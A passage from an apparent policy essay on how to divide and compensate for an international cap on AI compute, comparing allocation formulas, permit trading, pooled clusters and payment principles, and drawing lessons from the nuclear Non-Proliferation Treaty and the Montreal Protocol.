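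C does surprisingly badly under a formula designed to protect the right to develop. The formula cuts C's projected number of chips only slightly, but C still ends up with few, partly because that projection was low to begin with. Governments would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their projections. The index is better suited to deciding who should pay the restricted countries than to deciding who gets the chips.

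Emissions trading systems use another formula, called "benchmarking", to set allowances for companies. Bornstein and Bedi describe it as multiplying a company's output by a standard for how much pollution each unit of output should cause, and by an adjustment for special circumstances. A drafter could replace pollution with compute, and output with a measure such as the number of questions a country's models answer. This would reward efficient operators, but it would also give an advantage to those with the newest chips. It also doesn't guarantee a fixed total, because allowances grow with output.

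### When a share is too small to use

Suppose one useful cluster, a group of linked chips large enough for serious training, needs 30 units. C's position then looks quite different:

| Rule | A | B | C | Full clusters C can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | 68 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Convergence, year 5 of 20 | 58.8 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 0 |
| Basic needs, then past use | 55.5 | 28 | 16.5 | 0 |
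| Blend, w = 0.5 | 42.5 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 0 |
| Equal per capita | 10 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 1 |

The halfway blend gives C almost five times what it had, but C still can't build a cluster. *w* would have to be about 0.65 for C to reach 30 units by the blend alone, and that would reduce A to about 33. A latecomer's negotiator should therefore work out what the country wants to build before arguing about percentages.

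With a share below 30, C could still run existing models for its hospitals, adapt them to its languages or do research that needs only a few chips. There is less and less scope for such research, though. Barnett finds that the amount of hardware used to develop new methods roughly doubles each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

If the permits cover computation instead of chips, C could also save them, provided the treaty let it carry them forward. With 24.2 units a year, it could carry out a 30-unit training run after about fifteen months. A carbon quota allows saving automatically, because a country can emit its tonnes in any year. An annual compute budget expires at the end of the year unless the drafters allow carryover, which penalises countries that need time to build power stations. Saved permits should not let anyone exceed a ceiling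 on dangerous runs.

### Trading and auctioning permits

Trade can put leftover shares to use. Under the past-use, blended and equal-per-person formulas, the world can run only two complete clusters, although 100 units are enough for three. Under the blend, A has 12.5 units left after running one cluster, and C is 5.8 units short of running one. If C buys 5.8 of A's spare units, all three countries can run a cluster.

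Unfortunately, the more likely trade is for C to sell permits to A. C may have a large debt payment due and no electricity for a cluster, while A's companies are desperate for permits. The objection is that a finance minister could sell a permanent entitlement for money that is gone in three years. A later government with enough electricity to use it would then have to buy it back at a much higher price, if anyone would sell.

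That objection is serious for permanent sales but much weaker for leases. If C leases its 24.2 units to A for two years and spends the rent on power lines, it may be better able to use the units when they return. Banning even leases in order to protect C would leave it with permits it can't use. Shue suggested a useful limit, making some of poor people's emission allowances impossible to sell and leaving the rest to the market. For C, the part that can't be sold could be the 13 units for basic needs.

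Trade can also defeat the purpose of a limit. If the aim is to slow AI down everywhere, it doesn't matter who holds the 100 units. But Aarne and Petrie discuss caps on data-centre compute as a way to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others, and A could undo such a cap by leasing every other country's permits. A treaty with that aim would need to cap how many permits each country can hold, including leased ones. C would then earn less, because its richest customer would soon reach its cap and have to stop buying.

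An auction sells every permit to the highest bidder instead of allocating permits among countries. Suppose an international agency sold all 100 units at $1 billion each per year and divided the $100 billion equally among the 3 billion people. Everyone would get about $33, and C as a whole would get $43 billion. This is equivalent to equal per capita allocation in which everybody has to sell. The people of C would receive generous payments but might end up with no chips at all, so an auction addresses the complaint about poverty but not the one about dependence. Poor countries' companies would also bid at a disadvantage because they pay more to borrow, though the agency could reserve some permits for them.

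The usual argument against auctioning permits is weaker under a global cap. Bornstein and Bedi explain that most large emissions trading systems give permits away partly to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. A global cap would leave no such places, though companies would lobby just as hard for free permits.

### Pooled facilities

C's 1,300 million people might live in one country or, as in Africa, in more than fifty. If fifty equal countries divided C's 24.2 units, each would have less than half a unit, and no realistic formula would give any of them enough for a cluster. They could build one together if they pooled their permits and leased another six units.

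Researchers already share public computers through the European Union's joint supercomputing programme and the US National AI Research Resource. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites both and recommends new or larger facilities whose mandates explicitly serve developing countries. Development banks would help to pay, and independent reviewers would check who gets time on the machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which mid-sized economies would share the expensive first stage of training.

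Pooling suits AI because the members can train a model once and all use it. It also reduces the number of large training runs, which helps if each one carries some risk. But some country has to host the cluster, and its government could cut off the other members, much as the US government cut off foreign users in June 2026. A country that joins a pool still depends on its partners, but it has a vote, and many latecomers would reasonably prefer that to depending on a foreign company.

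### What anyone has proposed for AI

There seem to be few published proposals for allocating AI compute among states, and none as carefully worked out as the carbon formulas. The Diffusion Rule's equal allowances were one government's decision, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule for dividing new chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would struggle to agree on an acceptable balance of power, and they offer no formula for one.

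*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes national caps. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls its recommended course Plan A, and an outside commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the main terms. Participating countries would let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year, which gives the United States a cap of 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032.

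Companies would buy permits from the state at auction and could trade them freely, and the state would pay the revenue to its citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a capital tax that funds a basic income, and notes that a narrow group would still own the machines. Ownership would also be narrow among countries. A state with few permits to sell would have little to pay its citizens, so the dividend would do little for Malawians unless the treaty gave Malawi permits or a share of the leading countries' revenue.

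According to the commentary, the national caps will be the hardest part to negotiate. China has more robots than the United States, so equal shares per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. For chips, the positions would presumably be reversed, with the United States favoring caps based on existing holdings. A latecomer could test both governments' sincerity by asking them to accept the same formula for robots and chips.

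Plan A's growing cap would make a fair division much easier to accept, because country A would give up part of its future growth instead of switching off machines that its people already rely on. Suppose the 100 units became 400 after a year, and shares converged on equal shares per person over five years. After the first year, A's share would have fallen from 75% to 62%, but its holdings would have risen from 75 units to 248. C's holdings would have risen from 5 units to about 51. If the size of a useful cluster also grew fourfold each year, C would not have one until the fourth year, which is still much sooner than under a twenty-year convergence.

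## Deciding who should pay the restricted countries

However negotiators divide a limit on AI, some countries will end up with less than they would have built for themselves. Money is the obvious way to compensate them, but the parties cannot decide who should pay until they agree what the payment is for, because the possible reasons for paying lead to very different sums.

### What the payment is for

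Suppose country C, with its 1.3 billion people, has an income of $4 trillion a year, and a cap on chips slows its growth by half a percentage point a year. C loses $20 billion in the first year. After five years, its economy is about 2.5% smaller than it would have been, a loss of $100 billion a year.

Complying costs much less, perhaps $1 billion a year for inspectors, customs records and monitored buildings. C could also ask for payment because other countries' models already put it at risk. If those models have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost C $400 billion, a tenth of its income, C's expected loss is $4 billion a year.

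Forgone growth is the largest claim a restricted country could make and the hardest to prove. Page defends a scheme in which rich states pay poorer ones to leave forests standing, and whoever runs such a scheme has to judge whether anyone would otherwise have cut the trees down. Claims over AI restrictions raise the same problem. Malawi, for example, would have trouble showing that it had been about to buy 50,000 H100 chips.

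The strongest claim is for compliance costs. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), argues that people who lack essentials "should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation". He compares the climate bargain to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and mend your roof, without promising him a meal. The comparison assumes that the roof is mainly your problem. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the drafters of a ban believe, C is also at risk and has its own reason to help, but it still may not be able to afford the inspectors.

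The leading countries would owe payment for risk even if they restricted nobody. Paying also shouldn't entitle them to keep imposing that risk. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that it is wrong to knowingly let people come to harm and plan to compensate them afterwards. After a large enough AI disaster, there might be nobody left to compensate.

### Stopping people from endangering others

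A country has no claim to compensation for being stopped from building something that might kill people, just as a drunk driver has no claim to taxi fare from the police who take his keys.

Robert Nozick, who opposed redistribution, thought this was too simple. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered people with epilepsy, whom the law might forbid to drive even though many of them would never cause an accident. Because driving is an ordinary and important part of life that other people are allowed to do, Nozick concluded that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate the people it disadvantages. He didn't extend this to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people.

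A government that wants a model for designing pathogens is like the person in Nozick's example who wants to play Russian roulette on others, and nobody owes it compensation. A hospital network that loses its chips because a cap treats it the same as a weapons laboratory can claim full compensation. Most disputes will concern a country that wants to train a large general model, as the leaders did. That country resembles Nozick's driver with epilepsy, at least if the leaders keep running their own models. On Nozick's reasoning, it could claim compensation for the disadvantage, such as the extra cost of renting a foreign model, but not for all the profit it had hoped to make.

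### Charging those who caused the problem

Shue starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents teach their children. If one party gains by imposing burdens on others without their consent, those others may later demand that it take on extra burdens at least equal to the advantage it took. Writers usually call this the polluter-pays principle. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a narrower version in 1974 that requires only that prices include the cost of future pollution.

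The polluter-pays principle fits AI less well than it fits the climate. Early emitters used up room in the atmosphere, which is a large part of the reason that latecomers must now emit less. Under a cap on the world's chips, the leaders' holdings leave less room for latecomers in much the same way. Under a ceiling on the size of training runs, however, the leaders' holdings don't reduce what latecomers may do. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is too dangerous for anyone, it would have been too dangerous for country C even if country A had never trained a model. Country A is still responsible for the risk from the models it has already built, and the polluter-pays principle supports a claim against it for that risk.

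Companies that trained the early models might argue that nobody knew of the danger. Shue replies that holding someone responsible differs from punishing them. He thinks it is fair to charge a factory owner for harm he couldn't foresee, though not to charge him double or triple damages. Caney thinks this is too hard on people who had no way of knowing. He also rejects the argument that they should pay because they would have carried on even if they had known, since it blames them for a choice they never faced. He proposes that people who were excusably ignorant should pay only if they gained from the harmful activity, and only in line with what they gained.

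Ignorance of the risk excuses very little in the case of AI. If a company's stock of chips doubled every year, it bought seven-eighths of them in the last three years, after the 2023 public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Under Caney's rule, the company would also owe something for the remaining eighth if those chips made money.

The "polluter" could be a company or a state. Caney applies the principle to anyone who contributes, including individuals, companies, cities and international lenders. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so only a few companies would have to be charged. But companies can move, split up, go bankrupt or pass the charge on to customers, some of whom live in C. States are easier to hold to a treaty, and the leading states chose not to limit their companies, so it makes sense for the state to owe the money and recover it from its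 companies. The state where a data centre's owner has its headquarters should pay, or Malaysia would have to pay for Amazon's data centres in Johor.

A leading state may argue that latecomers have also gained from its AI. Shue answers the same argument about industrialisation by noting that poor countries mostly paid for the medicines and machines they received, and went into debt to do it. Latecomers likewise pay for AI subscriptions, but they get some open-weight models for free. A fair calculation of what the leading state owes would subtract something for those models and add something for the text that writers in latecomer countries supplied without payment.

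### Charging those who gained

Page argues in *Give it up for climate change* (2012) that the states that benefited most from the activities that cause climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. This beneficiary-pays principle can require people to pay even if they did nothing wrong, and Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, defends it even for people who benefited without knowing it.

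Butt imagines four farmers on an island. One secretly tries to divert the river to her own land but makes a mistake. Her crop fails and so does one neighbour's, while a second neighbour harvests 400 kilos instead of her usual 200. The fourth farmer has 700 kilos, all from hard work. The ruined neighbour needs 200 kilos to survive, and the farmer who diverted the river is dead. If ability to pay were all that mattered, the hard-working farmer would have to provide the food. Butt finds this hard to accept when the second neighbour's surplus came from the ruined neighbour's water.

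The philosopher Robert Fullinwider objected to the principle with an example. My neighbour pays a company to resurface his drive, an enemy of his switches the instructions, and the workers resurface mine instead. Fullinwider thinks I owe my neighbour nothing, because I never asked for the work. Butt answers that I may owe him something without owing him everything. If the job cost £500 but was worth only £200 to me, I can pay £200 and be no worse off. Beneficiaries therefore owe no more than they gained, which can leave part of the bill unpaid.

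Butt's argument also requires an injustice, and a justified freeze isn't one. A leading state could therefore say that it gained lawfully from a good rule and owes nothing. But if a freeze is fair only when somebody pays the countries it disadvantages, then keeping the gain while they go unpaid is unjust. Butt points to a precedent in the law of restitution, under which a person may have to return money paid to her by mistake, even though nobody did wrong.

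*Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the principle that beneficiaries should pay, both for climate change and in general. Caney has a stranger objection, which Butt discusses at length in *‘The Polluter Pays’*. Without the industrial revolution, different couples would have met and had different children. People alive today would not exist, so they can't be better off because of it. The objection hardly matters for AI, because nearly everyone who would pay or receive money now was born before the present boom.

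Measuring the gain is a more practical difficulty. One method is to compare rents before and after a freeze. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour before the freeze and $3 afterwards. Over a year of 8,760 hours, its owner earns an extra $8,760. If A's companies own 20.5 million of these chips, they gain about $180 billion that year.

The same companies also lose what they would have earned from larger models, so a treaty that actually stops the leaders may leave them poorer overall. Beneficiary-pays would then raise no money, however much C had lost. Share prices on the day of the announcement would reflect both effects, but also any other news investors heard that day.

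### Charging those who can afford it

The ability-to-pay principle bases contributions on what each party has now, regardless of the past. Shue illustrates it with three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each contributes one-third, the rate is equal, but the poorest is left with $600, which is too little to survive. Shue concludes that those with more should normally pay at a higher rate. He says "normally" because a steep rate may discourage people from producing things that everyone needs.

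The usual objection to making rich countries pay is that even those that never trained a large model would have to help pay for a problem that others created. Caney replies that some innocent party will bear the burden whatever happens. If the rich don't pay, either the poor will or the victims will go without, and both have a better reason to complain than the rich do. He adds that we already accept duties to help people we haven't harmed, such as a stranger who falls ill at the next table, as long as the duty doesn't demand too much.

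Butt replies that when someone breaks your window, you don't ask who in the village can best afford a new one. This reasoning works when the culprit is known and able to pay, but it helps less when no single party caused the cost, as with a danger that comes from the technology itself.

### Caney's combination

Caney combines two principles. Under the first, people pay for the harm they caused, unless paying would push them below a decent standard of living. Under the second, the wealthy pay for the remaining harm, and those whose wealth came about unjustly pay more. For climate change, the remaining harm comes from emissions by people now dead, warming that humans didn't cause, and emissions that poor people need.

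Harm caused by people who have since died is a much smaller problem in AI than in climate change. The largest part of the loss for which no living person is responsible would probably be what a restricted country loses because a technology is dangerous whoever builds it. Nobody caused that loss, just as nobody caused natural warming.

Caney argues that the owners of unjustly acquired wealth should pay more because they have one fewer objection to paying. Like anyone rich, they can argue that taxes discourage work or restrict freedom, but they can't argue that they got the money fairly. He first applies this to wealth from polluting and then extends it to wealth from any injustice, including slavery and the seizure of land. The extension is consistent, but it would bring centuries of other grievances into a negotiation about chips. He also gives no formula for how much more the unjustly wealthy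 should pay.

Even the poor have some duties. Caney thinks they shouldn't choose a high-emission path if a clean one costs them little more. Likewise, a latecomer that can meet its needs with small models has a weak claim to payment for giving up large ones.

### A bill of $100 billion

Suppose C loses $100 billion a year, or about $77 per person, and the other countries agree to cover the loss. Country A has an income of $30 trillion and B has $20 trillion. A fourth country, D, has 100 million people, an income of $6 trillion and no AI industry. The freeze raises A's income by $180 billion and B's by $20 billion.

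Under ability-to-pay, only income above $10,000 per person counts, which is $27 trillion in A, $6 trillion in B and $5 trillion in D. For Caney's combination, suppose that A and B caused $60 billion of the loss, which is split according to past holdings. The remainder, $40 billion, is split according to ability to pay, with no extra charge for unjust wealth.

| Rule | A pays ($ billion) | B pays ($ billion) | D pays ($ billion) |
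|---|---|---|---|
| Past holdings (polluter-pays) | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Gain from the freeze (beneficiary-pays) | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Income above $10,000 a head (ability-to-pay) | 71 | 16 | 13 |
| Caney's combination | 76 | 19 | 5 |

B does worst under past holdings, because that rule is based on how many chips a country has and doesn't adjust for income, which is about $14,000 per person in B and $60,000 in D. B does best under beneficiary-pays, because it gains only $1 billion from the freeze per unit of compute, while A gains $2.4 billion. A may gain more because its companies sell to the whole world, while B's sell mostly at home.

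D owes money only when wealth counts toward a country's share. It then owes $13 billion, which is 0.22% of its income and close to A's 0.24%. The income threshold matters most to B, which would owe about $28 billion if the threshold were $5,000 a head and nothing if it were $20,000. A threshold based on national averages also misses B's rich citizens, so a carefully written treaty would use data on individual incomes where available.

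Shue found that all his principles implied that the rich industrial countries should pay first. Applied to AI restrictions, the principles give the same answer for A but different answers for B, which has a large AI industry and a modest income per head, much like China.

If the bill were $300 billion, the rules would differ more. Under beneficiary-pays, A and B would owe only the $200 billion they had gained, and C would have to find the other $100 billion elsewhere. Ability-to-pay could cover the full bill, since $300 billion is less than 1% of the three countries' income above the threshold.

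### Ways to raise the money

States could pay fixed shares each year, as they do for the UN's regular budget. These assessed contributions suit ability-to-pay because the shares can follow income, but nobody can force a state to pay. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, report that Secretary-General António Guterres warned in January of "imminent financial collapse" at the UN, citing record unpaid contributions. A fund with three payers would be even more fragile. A owes at least $71 billion under every rule in the table, so C would get at most $29 billion if A refused to pay.

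Even the targets for voluntary AI funding have been modest. Guterres called in February for a $3 billion Global Fund for all countries, according to GDN Online. That is 3% of C's bill for one year. A UN report outlines voluntary financing to bring every country to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", in the words of Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This aid is for countries that lack AI, whether or not anyone has restricted them.

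A levy on large training runs would raise nothing under a treaty that bans them. If the treaty allowed ten a year, the levy on each would have to be $10 billion to raise $100 billion a year. A tax on chip sales would also raise little under a freeze, because companies would buy only replacements.

A yearly charge on installed chips would work better, and it would also discourage stockpiling. If A and B's companies own 26 million H100s in total, in the same 75 to 20 ratio as before, a charge of about $3,850 per chip would raise $100 billion. But each country's share would depend on its companies' holdings, so B would pay $21 billion, slightly more than it gains from the freeze. Owners would also pass part of the charge on to customers, so C's clinics would need a refund to avoid paying for their own compensation.

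Taking a share of AI companies' profits comes closest to charging those who gain. At a rate of 10%, the companies would need to make $1 trillion a year in profit to cover C's bill. A growing company that spends heavily on data centres may report a loss, and accountants can move profits to another country. Revenue is harder to hide, and the 25% US charge on H200 sales to China is a precedent for taking a share of a chip company's revenue. That money goes to the US government, though, rather than to the people the controls restrict.

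Leading states may prefer a profit share because most of the payments would come later, when AI has made everyone richer. Caney rejects a similar proposal to leave the costs of climate change to wealthier future generations, because the damage grows in the meantime and some of it can't be undone. C's losses would also start in the first year, and a country that can't build power lines now will fall further behind while it waits.

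### How rich countries kept their climate promises

In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. By the OECD's count they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, then passed the target in 2022 with $115.9 billion. The promise set no share for each country, so no single government was accountable for the shortfall.

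Even the totals are disputed. About 69% of public climate finance in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counted at face value. Oxfam counted only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift, left out spending it considered only loosely related to the climate, and put the real value for 2020 at between $21 billion and $24.5 billion. Heras and Gupta (2025), in *North-south relations, responsibilities, and agendas in Earth System Governance*, argue that richer countries repeatedly control the forums, agendas and decisions in such negotiations. Here the OECD, whose members are mostly donors, chose the counting method, a decision that is easy to overlook.

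The next promise, made in Baku in 2024, was for at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. Franczak and Abrar describe a sharp contraction in development aid, so a new AI fund could easily just relabel money that poor countries were already receiving.

C has leverage that the recipients of climate finance lacked, because the leaders want it to give something up. Before it accepts the limit, C can insist on a named share for each payer and on receiving the first payment. It can also reserve the right to buy more chips whenever the money is late. It should insist on grants, too. If its $100 billion came in the same mix as public climate finance in 2022, about $69 billion would be loans, and C would be covering the cost of the restriction by borrowing from the countries that imposed it.

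## Learning from two earlier bargains: nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Two older treaties show what latecomers can get in return for accepting a limit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states promised never to build nuclear weapons, while five states kept theirs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut, and later to give up, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of those chemicals. Several AI proposals borrow from the nuclear treaty, though the ozone treaty has the better reputation for fairness.

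### What the nuclear treaty promised

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years. The date had passed before the treaty was signed, so no country could rush to meet it. But the cutoff doesn't expire, so India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, can still join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

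Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states gives up nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material. The treaty doesn't require the five to accept the same inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, each member undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, for which it gives no date.

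When the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, according to the list published by the IAEA. The abstainers included India, Brazil, Malawi and France, even though the cut-off date favoured France.

The largest benefit to these countries, which neither promise mentions, is their neighbours' restraint. A state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and cost also discouraged governments, but this restraint should still be counted among the benefits latecomers received.

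### Peaceful technology and the suppliers' controls

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme delivers much of the help promised in Article IV. It has trained radiotherapists and plant breeders, and helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly in the 1990s by releasing sterilised males. The work is useful, but the budget is small. In the early 2020s the programme's main fund had a target of around €90 million a year for more than 140 countries and territories, or roughly €600,000 each. Contributions to that fund are voluntary, whereas members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget. IAEA members can also receive help without having joined the NPT, so the help is hardly a reward for giving up nuclear weapons.

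Article V also promised members cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful projects, such as digging canals. Nobody set up the international body that was supposed to supply them, and governments lost interest in the idea.

In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT and called the explosion peaceful. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. They agreed to be especially careful with equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, because both processes can produce material for a reactor or a bomb. In 1992 the group made it a general condition of major sales that the buyer accept inspection of *all* its nuclear activities.

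The danger was real, and the group's inspection rule changed little for NPT members, which had already accepted such inspections. But the restraint on enrichment equipment did affect them. After a state outside the treaty misused a reactor, states that had kept their promises found it harder to buy some of the technology Article IV encouraged them to develop. The suppliers made these rules among themselves, so most of the countries affected had no vote. An AI treaty that promised "peaceful" access would face the same problem, because a cluster that trains a weather model can also train a dangerous one.

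### India's complaint and its exemption

India had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it forbade new arsenals but left existing ones alone. After India tested again in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, made this complaint in a *Foreign Affairs* essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He was right that the treaty treats states differently depending on whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. But India's weapons did not help the other countries the treaty barred from having them, and its tests gave Pakistan another reason to conduct its own, which it did later that May.

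In September 2008, after strong pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Supporters argued that inspectors would see more reactors than before and that India had not spread weapons technology to others. Both points have some weight. But South Africa had dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and Brazil had joined without building any. India now had similar access to foreign reactors and fuel without giving up anything comparable. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. Evidently, states with large markets or value as allies can renegotiate a rule that smaller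 states must obey. This gives latecomers one more reason to distrust an AI club that grants exemptions case by case.

### The disarmament promise

The nuclear states have made some progress toward Article VI's goal of disarmament. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, mostly because of American and Russian cuts. But the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), a group of non-nuclear states, says that progress has stalled and a new arms race has begun. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) add in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that China has built roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

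Non-nuclear states once had some leverage over the pace of disarmament. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, along with political commitments that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the ban has never entered into force. The non-nuclear states had given up a scheduled chance to refuse an extension in exchange for further promises. Changing the treaty requires the consent of all five nuclear states.

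Members still review the treaty every five years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to deadlock over a single regional issue, Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president called the sentence a very important reason for the failure, though not the only one.

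The collapse is therefore weak evidence about fairness, but the edits to the draft are better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear states, which were quarrelling over almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments about their own weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted or weakened passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* notes that many non-nuclear states had wanted "time specific commitments". Sethi and Samudra conclude that the drafts left the nuclear states to set their own pace.

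A nuclear state can answer that it would be foolish to disarm while its rivals are building weapons. That may be true, but all five can use the same argument to put off disarming indefinitely, including at the next review in 2031.

### The ozone treaty's delay for low users

The Montreal Protocol sorts countries by how much of the controlled chemicals they used rather than by when they started. Under the original wording, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could comply ten years later than other countries. It could increase its use in the meantime, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person, at a time when Americans were using more than a kilogram each.

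For the largest countries this left a great deal of room. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in 1987:

1.9 billion × 0.3 kg = 570,000 tonnes a year

At the time, that was roughly half of the world's use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. If both countries had raised their use to the limit, or had stayed out of the treaty and exceeded that limit, they could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

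At first the Montreal Protocol offered latecomers only a loose promise in return. Members would "facilitate" aid, credits and access to substitutes, with no set amount and no fund. China and India stayed out. In 1990, members meeting in London agreed to create a fund, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* shows that donors openly tied money to membership. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fairer of the two treaties therefore began with a promise about as vague as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and latecomers improved it by refusing to join while the other members still needed them.

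Developing countries weren't completely free when they bargained over the Montreal Protocol, because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Refusing would have been costly for small countries with little bargaining power.

The delay survived through later amendments, although its length varies:

| Chemicals | Richer countries finish | Developing countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
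| HCFCs, the first substitutes | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | Cut to 15% of baseline by 2036 | Cut to 20% by 2045, or to 15% by 2047 |

Small exceptions remain for servicing old equipment and a few other uses. Both groups end up at zero, or at similar levels for HFCs, and the richer countries get there first.

The starting point for the cuts was less well designed. A developing country could measure its CFC cuts against its average use from 1995 to 1997, a period still eight years away when the drafters chose it. This gave factories a reason to use more CFCs in those years. The limit of 0.3 kilograms also applied to the baseline, which restrained this incentive.

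### Paying "agreed incremental costs"

Since 1990 the treaty has had a Multilateral Fund, which must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, in the words of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*. An incremental cost is the extra cost of obeying the treaty:

incremental cost = cost of changing over − cost the firm would have had anyway − savings from the change

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment. It would have spent $1 million replacing old machines in any case, and the new process saves $200,000 in electricity. The Fund would pay $1.8 million. It would pay nothing for sales the factory might otherwise have made, so nobody has to estimate forgone growth.

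The word "agreed" matters as much as "incremental" because somebody has to accept the factory's figures. Before the London meeting, Brazil, China, Egypt and India were already preparing their own estimates of what the change would cost, according to an Ozone Secretariat record of the talks. One delegation at those talks wanted the money to come from the World Bank's existing resources, but Article 10 requires contributions to be additional to other aid. Donors divide the cost by the UN scale of assessments, which mostly follows national income, so the Fund applies a form of the ability-to-pay principle.

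An executive committee decides how to spend the money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* gives seven seats to developing countries and seven to the rest, and the chair alternates between the groups each year. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all fourteen voting, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group, so neither group can pass a decision against most of the other.

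The Ozone Secretariat's amended *Article 5* also ties developing countries' duties to aid, stating that their ability to comply "will depend upon" receiving finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because the help fell short may notify the secretariat. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members next meet.

This protection lasts beyond that meeting only if the members vote to extend it, and the vote also needs a majority of the richer countries. The governments that failed to pay could therefore let the protection lapse by not agreeing to extend it.

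### What the ozone money bought

Donors paid the Fund a little over $4 billion between 1991 and the end of 2019. It has paid, mainly through grants, to close chemical plants, convert factories and train customs officers (Multilateral Fund). Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 147 developing countries together were ahead of schedule on HCFCs, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and that HFC use in developing countries began falling in 2023.

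The Fund can't take all the credit, because substitutes became cheaper and manufacturers wanted to sell to countries that had banned the old chemicals. Few global treaties have done as well as this one, despite some cheating. Around 2018 scientists traced new emissions of a banned CFC largely to eastern China, and the atmosphere still contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can explain.

The latest funding round is less encouraging. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of it. Many delegates said the sum didn't reflect real needs (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), while the secretariat calls it adequate.

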